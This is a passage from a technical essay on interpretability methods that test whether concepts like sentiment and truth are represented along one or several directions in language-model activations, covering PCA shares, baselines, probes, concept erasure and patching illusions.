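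They also found that the emotions form a V, with neutral at the point and the favourable and unfavourable emotions along the two arms. A V needs two dimensions, one for valence and one for strength of feeling. Tigges and colleagues likewise found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. Subtracting an unfavourable text from an equally strong favourable one cancels the strength dimension, so contrast pairs for sentiment would normally miss it.

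Steering experiments suggest that valence and arousal are at least partly separate. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, derived an axis for each from 27 emotion vectors. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the arousal axis made its writing more or less excited with almost no change in sentiment. Steering along the valence axis changed sentiment strongly, but steering in either direction also raised arousal, as the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal would predict. Describing a text's emotion thus takes several dimensions, although about one may be enough to represent whether the text is favourable.

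The sentiment direction lies only partly within the space spanned by emotion directions. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen 2.5 models. These directions spanned seven dimensions, which contained 41% to 67% of the squared length of a sentiment direction computed from tweets or film reviews. Seven random dimensions contained about 1% or less.

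The rest could come from attitudes outside the eight emotions, such as boredom with a film, or from differences in topic between favourable and unfavourable texts. Erasing all seven dimensions at one layer lowered accuracy from about 87% to 78% on tweets, but by only 1.5 to 4.2 points on film reviews.

Their results also include an outlier direction. Before correction, the difference between the pleasant and unpleasant emotion vectors had a cosine of only 0.04 to 0.23 with the sentiment direction. A single component accounted for over 99% of the variance in neutral text, and removing it from the emotion vectors raised the cosine to between 0.55 and 0.72.

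Models vary a lot in how much they rely on a valence direction. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, took the first component of nine average activations, one for each of eight emotions and one for neutral text, and erased it at every layer. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.0% to 82.5% in Llama 3 8B, from 84.4% to 68.6% in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 87.6% to 50.5% in Qwen3-8B. Erasing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

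Llama may store sentiment in more places, or Radwan's axis may be a poorer estimate of Llama's sentiment direction. The collapse in Qwen3-8B's accuracy isn't clear evidence of a single sentiment direction either. An accuracy near 50% could mean that the model gave the same answer every time. Radwan also took the axis from block 23, although sentiment was easiest to read at block 31. Finally, Qwen3-8B has massive activations, so intervening on an axis that overlapped with their direction could have damaged the model for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

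## Which tests would show that a representation is low-dimensional?

No single test settles how many dimensions a concept has, because "one-dimensional" can be a claim about the geometry of the differences, about what a probe can read, or about what the model does. Work on refusal, truth and sentiment has often treated evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Running several tests helps to distinguish them. It makes sense to start with the easier tests, which need only stored activations, and to intervene on a running model later. Some of these tests are established, and others are proposals that mostly combine established methods.

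### Three shares on held-out pairs

The geometric claim is that the difference vectors lie near a line. To test it, a researcher can find the first principal component on some of the pairs and measure the share of variance it explains in the rest. The researcher can do this with the differences uncentred, centred, and uncentred but scaled to length one. If scaling lowers the share a lot, a few long differences were producing it. If the centred component points in a different direction from the uncentred one and still explains a good share of the variance in the held-out pairs, the differences need at least two directions.

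Held-out pairs correct the upward bias of small samples, but they overcorrect it. In the earlier case where one direction truly holds 20% of every difference and the rest is noise, the first component held about 36% with 5 pairs and 22% with 33. On new pairs, the expected share of a component found from $n$ pairs is

$$0.2 \times \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8/n},$$

or 11% with 5 pairs and 18% with 33. The true figure lies between the share on the original pairs and the share on new ones, so a wide gap is a sign of too few pairs.

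Texts that share material belong on the same side of the train-test split. Du and colleagues kept all sixteen texts about an event together, and Vicidomini kept each pair together so that its topic would not leak from the training data into the test data. Even so, new pairs from the same template repeat the template's confounds, so a high share of variance explained on held-out pairs shows only that the pattern is reproducible. Du and colleagues reported an uncentred share on held-out differences, but reporting all three versions together is a proposal.

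### What share would appear anyway?

A 60% share is impressive only if comparable data without the concept give much less. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this kind of criticism of two papers by Park and colleagues on how models arrange concepts. According to the post, the right angles and regular shapes in those papers appear practically everywhere, including where they should not.

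The obvious null baseline is to shuffle which text in each pair counts as positive. As explained earlier, though, this leaves an uncentred share unchanged, and it mostly just moves a centred share towards the uncentred one. Other comparison pairs are more useful:

| Comparison pairs | If their share is just as high |
|---|---|
| Two equally favourable reviews of the same hotel | Wording or an outlier direction may supply the variance |
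| Texts paired at random, ignoring class | The activations themselves may lie near a line |
| Pairs that differ in something unrelated, such as tense | Any contrast may look one-dimensional in this template |

A baseline made by randomly re-pairing the texts has to ignore whether each text is positive or negative. If every difference is still a positive text minus a negative one, the average difference remains, so the baseline still contains the concept.

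A share is a ratio, so it helps to compare squared lengths as well. Suppose the concept pairs have an average squared length of 10, with 8 units along the first component, while same-class pairs have an average of 6, with 5 along that same direction. The concept pairs have 3 more units along the direction, and those could well come from the concept, though the other 5 probably don't. The shares alone, 80% and 83%, would hide this difference and look like a complete failure. Using same-class pairs to judge a variance share is a proposal, though it has much in common with contrastive PCA.

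Random directions make a much weaker baseline. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that a random subspace with $k$ of $d$ dimensions holds a fraction $k/d$ of the total on average. For 3 dimensions out of 4,096 this is 0.07%, which is easy to exceed. They measured how much of a model's training signal fell in the subspace that a probe had found for a concept. They also computed the same figure for probes trained on random labels, one label per word, and subtracted it to remove whatever a probe can achieve by memorizing words.

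Shuffling labels within pairs does work for held-out accuracy, because the labels decide which end of the axis means "true" and which answers count as correct. Vicidomini measured the AUC of his truth axis at every layer and took the highest value, $A_{\text{obs}}$. He then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on $B = 200$ shuffled versions of the data. If $A_b$ is the highest AUC in shuffle $b$, the p-value is

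$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : A_b \ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

On his 45 well-known facts, the real AUC was 0.938. The shuffled AUCs averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664, so choosing the best layer raises the AUC expected by chance from 0.5 to almost 0.59. No shuffle reached the real value, which gives $p = 1/201$, or about 0.005. His hardest dataset had an AUC of only 0.638 but the same p-value, which is the smallest that 200 shuffles can produce. This permutation test is established and worth copying, but it shows only that an axis carries some information about truth, and other directions may carry more.

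### Crossing the concept with its likely confounds

A null baseline can show that the pairs have something special in common without showing that it is the concept. A crossed design separates the concept from a suspected confound by combining every value of one with every value of the other, equally often. Bürger and colleagues did this for truth and negation, and Du and colleagues for sentiment and style. If the confound has two values, $w = +1$ and $w = -1$, the average difference at each value is

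$$m_w = b + w\,g.$$

Here $b$ is the part of the concept's effect that stays the same when the confound changes, and $g$ is the part that reverses. If $g$ is much shorter than $b$, one direction approximates the concept's effect at both values of the confound.

Sampling noise makes the estimate of $g$ too long on average. One remedy is to estimate $g$ separately from two halves of the data and take the dot product of the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the product equals $\lVert g \rVert^2$ on average. When there is no real interaction, the product is near zero and can be negative. Chun and colleagues correct the participation ratio in a similar way. Crossed designs are established, but using this correction with contrast pairs is a proposal.

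A crossed design can also provide a hard test for a probe. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the feature that makes a model write "an apple" but "a banana". The rule depends on sound, but spelling nearly always gives the same answer. They therefore trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of about 9,000 tokens for which spelling and sound agree, then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". A classifier that had learned only spelling would have got every exception wrong. Theirs correctly classified all 41 exceptions in a Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model.

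The design covers only the confounds that someone thought of. The number of kinds of pair it needs also doubles with each two-valued confound, so five such confounds need 32.

### One axis, several axes and a full probe

If one direction holds all the readable information, more directions shouldn't help a probe on new data. The established way to check is to find the first $k$ components on training pairs, train a probe on the activations' positions along them, and measure how held-out AUC changes as $k$ grows, ending with a probe on the full activation. Vicidomini's results showed that a second component can add nothing even when the full probe does considerably better, so many values of $k$ are worth trying.

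Such a gap doesn't prove that there is a second dimension, because the probe may have found a better single direction, as with truth. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction along which a model represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 1 unit along a very noisy axis and by 0.1 units along a very quiet one. The best probe reads almost entirely from the quiet axis, even though the cosine between that axis and the shift is only 0.1. The comparison can therefore show that the first component isn't enough, but not how many dimensions the representation has.

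A stricter version is to train the probe on one part of a crossed design and test it on another. If a probe trained on restaurant reviews works on them but fails on film reviews, the direction that predicts sentiment probably differs between the two.

### Erasing a direction and training a new probe

Erasure seems to test the claim about reading more directly. If one direction holds everything, a new probe should fail once that direction is gone. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, does this repeatedly:

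1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing on held-out data.

The number of rounds can exceed the number of dimensions. In the example with the noisy and quiet axes, the first probe uses the quiet axis. Deleting its direction leaves nearly all of the shift along the noisy axis, so a single shift takes two rounds to remove. This may partly explain why *Null It Out* used 35 rounds on gender, even though deleting the difference of means seems to work about as well.

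*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids the repetition. Its goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer. For a concept with two values, this requires the average activations of the two classes to be equal. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations, LEACE replaces each activation $x$ with

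$$x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(x - \mu).$$

Read from the right, the formula subtracts the mean, rescales the activation so that all directions have equal variance, uses $P$ to keep only the part along the difference between the classes, undoes the scaling, and subtracts the result from $x$. Among methods of this form, LEACE changes the activations least. Deleting the difference of means also makes the class averages equal. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this simpler deletion is a special case of LEACE, for activations with zero mean and equal variance in every direction.

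When a concept has two values, the difference between the two class averages is one vector, so LEACE removes at most one direction after rescaling, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Deleting one well-chosen direction is enough to defeat linear probes for any such concept, however complicated its representation. If probe accuracy falls to chance after LEACE, that is therefore no evidence that the concept is one-dimensional. The same is true of RLACE, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as a game between a linear predictor and an eraser that may delete only a fixed number of directions.

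The test is more informative if a researcher deletes the first component itself (which is not always the direction LEACE would choose), trains a non-linear probe after the erasure, or trains the new probe within one part of a crossed design, such as restaurant reviews only. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise distinguishes erasure over all the data from erasure within each group. Erasing and retraining on the whole dataset is an established method, while retraining within each part to find extra dimensions is a proposal.

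The choice of metric also matters, because AUC can stay somewhat above 0.5 even after perfect linear erasure. Suppose three positive texts score 2, −1 and −1 and three negative texts all score 0. The two averages are equal, as they are after perfect linear erasure, but reversing the sign of the scores gives an AUC of 0.67.

Small samples cause the same two problems as in the study of 55 kinds of harm. When dimensions outnumber examples, a new probe can overfit its training data even after erasure, so only held-out results are informative. Deletion is also incomplete when the estimate of the direction is noisy. Suppose the total variance within each class is 25 times the squared distance between the class means. The difference of means estimated from 120 texts, half in each class, would have a squared cosine of about 0.55 with the true difference, and deleting the estimated direction would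 leave about 45% of the true direction's squared length. With 3,000 texts, about 3% would remain.

Razdan and Balamurugan ran this test on seven traits in three models. For each trait in each model, they fitted the eraser on 120 activations, trained a new probe on 40 others and tested it on another 40. Average accuracy fell from 89.3% to 66.3% after LEACE and to 66.9% after INLP removed 20 directions, while deleting random directions barely changed it. The remaining accuracy probably reflects estimation error to a large extent, because LEACE should remove everything a linear probe could use from the data it was fitted on. It is therefore weak evidence that these traits have many dimensions.

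Kim and Lee had far more data. After they deleted their direction for sound, the cross-validated accuracy of a new linear classifier fell from over 99.8% to between 38% and 52%, and a non-linear probe also stayed near chance. The non-linear result makes this much better evidence for one dimension than a drop in linear accuracy alone. The accuracies below 50% are a little odd. They may have occurred because the deleted direction was estimated from the same tokens used for cross-validation, which can make the remaining pattern in each held-out part the reverse of the pattern in the training part. Using separate tokens for the two steps would avoid this.

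### Intervening on the model

Testing a claim about behaviour requires changing a model as it runs. If one direction is responsible for the whole effect, deleting it should remove the effect, deleting several more directions should add little, and deleting matched random directions should do almost nothing. The comparison with several directions matters because one direction can be enough to change a behaviour even when other directions can also change it, as with the cones of refusal directions.

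Kim and Lee created 500 artificial tokens whose embeddings resembled those of real words, and set each token's position along their consonant-vowel direction to 30 different values. They asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence containing the artificial token. As the position moved from the consonant side to the vowel side, the models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an". The models had never seen these tokens in training, so they can't have memorized which article goes with them. This is good evidence that the direction affects the choice, but changing the position along one direction can't show that no other direction affects it.

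Random directions are a weak control. A stronger control matches the intervention in everything except the component being tested. Razdan and Balamurugan tested an intervention that measured each activation from a centre specific to the trait, applied a filter fitted to the trait, and doubled the result. Their control kept the centre and the doubling but left out the filter. In 12 comparisons, the two versions' average scores differed by at most 5.25 points on a 100-point scale for how strongly the text expressed the trait, and every confidence interval included zero, although the texts themselves differed in 285 of 480 pairs. If they had compared the intervention only with the unmodified model, they could have attributed effects of the centre and the doubling to the filter.

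The behaviour measured also matters. For example, the transfer check described earlier helps distinguish a vector that improves reasoning from one that only favours an answer label.

### A dormant pathway

Even a successful intervention can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines patching, which means running a model on one input while replacing part of an activation with its value from another input. If patching along one direction produces the output expected for the other input, that direction seems to hold the relevant concept.

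Their simplest example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The output is always $x$, and only the third value does any work. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but nothing reads it. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always zero. Patching from input 3 into input 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

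$$(1, 0, 1) \;\to\; (2, 1, 1), \qquad y = 2 \times 1 + 1 = 3.$$

The output is exactly right for input 3, although the direction doesn't include the value that normally carries the signal. The inputs differ in the disconnected value, and the patch converts part of that difference into a change in the dormant value.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small with sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should finish such a sentence with "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names. They did this once in the hidden values of a feed-forward layer, a component that adds its output to the main activation, and once in the main activation itself. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

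| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Main activation |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, the direction has little effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer pushes the model slightly the other way. In the main activation, the direction works nearly as well without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider only the direction in the main activation faithful to how the model works. Using 100 dimensions instead of one made the illusion in the feed-forward layer slightly stronger. They even found an effective direction there after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

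Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how a part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the direction in which the output increases fastest, scaled by how fast it increases. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length one changes the output by approximately

$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

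Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching everything. One direction can exceed this total only if the others together push the output back. A search that rewards larger effects will tend to find such a direction. If $w$ points the same way for every input and makes an angle $\theta$ with the average $\Delta$, the largest effect available to one direction is

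$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole. The median angle in their tasks with two possible answers was 79.7 degrees, measured just before the output in models that don't cap their output scores. At that angle the factor is about 3.3.

They recommend also patching the whole activation at the same place and reporting the ratio of the direction's effect to the whole activation's effect. At the word "cherished" in a film review, a learned direction in a small Qwen model had 8.5 times the effect of the whole activation. The search for a direction with a large effect explains most of that excess better than anything the model normally does there. Tigges and colleagues' learned sentiment direction had a published score of 109.8%, on a scale where patching the whole activation scores 100%. A re-run gave 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%,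 so that excess may be noise. Differences of means should show no excess in simple cases, since they aren't chosen for having a large effect.

The ratio is useful but doesn't always reveal the illusion. In the three-value network, patching the misleading direction changes the output from 1 to 3, and so does patching everything, so the ratio is exactly 1. A researcher still has to remove the disconnected part and check whether the effect remains.

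"Illusion" may be too strong a word in some cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Wu and colleagues' reply that well-supported cases could be "evidence of latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that in the three-value network, rotating the hidden values makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. But a direction that works only under intervention shouldn't count toward the number of dimensions a model normally uses.

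### One feature or several?

If the tests show two dimensions, the concept might be a single feature that needs both, or two simple features that appear in the same data. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts of a location. Dog breeds, each with its own direction, would be parts that are never active together. The days of the week form a circle, which doesn't split either way. Knowing a day's position along one axis narrows down its position along the other, however the axes are rotated.

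Real data rarely meet these definitions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b).$$

Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, so a value near zero suggests two independent features. The mixture index is

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; \Pr\!\left(\lvert v \cdot f + c\rvert < \varepsilon\sqrt{E\bigl[(v \cdot f + c)^2\bigr]}\right),$$

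which is the largest fraction of points that fit inside a thin band, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in their tests. A high value suggests that one part is usually inactive. Compared with typical groups of sparse autoencoder features, the days of the week had a higher separability index and a lower mixture index, which is what an irreducible feature should show. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also indicated that the models use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

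*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defends the view that features are one-dimensional, arguing that such features should be able to reproduce these shapes. It identifies twelve features for months in a sparse autoencoder. But Engels and colleagues also expected a sparse autoencoder to cover a circle with many overlapping directions, so finding the twelve features doesn't show which view is right. Both views are compatible with the circle occupying two dimensions, and they differ on whether to call it one feature.

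### A case with a known answer

The differences $3a + b$ for restaurants and $3a - b$ for films need two directions, so they are a useful test case. The uncentred share is 90% along $a$, and scaling the differences to equal length doesn't change it because their lengths are already equal. The centred share is 100% along $b$. Either share alone would suggest one dimension, but together they show both directions. Null baselines don't help much. Same-class pairs would probably lack a comparable component, so the 90% would look genuine and the comparison would not reveal $b$. A crossed design that includes topic separates the common part, $3a$, from the interaction, $b$. Crossing sentiment with text length instead would miss $b$.

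The tests of reading can make a representation look one-dimensional when it isn't. If there is little scatter, the direction $a$ already separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones perfectly, so a full probe can't do better. Deleting $a$ gives the two classes the same average, and a new linear probe trained on all the reviews fails. But even after the deletion, a probe trained only on restaurant reviews succeeds, and so does one trained only on film reviews, with the opposite sign. A non-linear probe can also succeed on all the reviews if it can tell restaurants from films.

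An intervention can detect $b$ only if later layers use it. Even then, reversing $b$ could have opposite effects on restaurant and film reviews that average to zero, so the researcher would have to measure the effect on each topic separately.

The result of a separability test depends on the mix of texts. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a favourable review and $-1$ for an unfavourable one, and let $t$ be $+1$ for a restaurant and $-1$ for a film. An activation's position along $a$ depends on $s$, and its position along $b$ depends on the product $st$. With equal numbers of each kind of review, $s$ and $st$ are independent, so the test finds two simple features. If 90% of the reviews are about restaurants, $st$ usually equals $s$ and the two share about 0.53 of a possible 1 bit of information, so the same representation would look much less separable.

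| Test | Claim | Main way it can mislead | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three shares on held-out pairs | Geometry | New pairs repeat the template's confounds | Proposal |
| Share in comparison pairs | Geometry | Same-class pairs lack interactions with the label | Proposal |
| Label permutation | Reading | An axis can pass without being the only one | Established |
| Crossed design | Geometry, reading | It misses factors that nobody crossed | Established |
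| One axis, $k$ axes and a full probe | Reading | A better single direction can look like an extra dimension | Established |
| Erasing and retraining on all the data | Reading | One deletion can defeat linear probes for any two-valued concept | Established |
| Erasing and retraining within each group | Reading | Small samples leave part of the direction behind | Proposal |
| Intervening on one, $k$ and random directions | Behaviour | The effect can come from a dormant pathway | Established |
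| Separability and mixture scores | One feature or several | The result depends on the mix of texts | Established |
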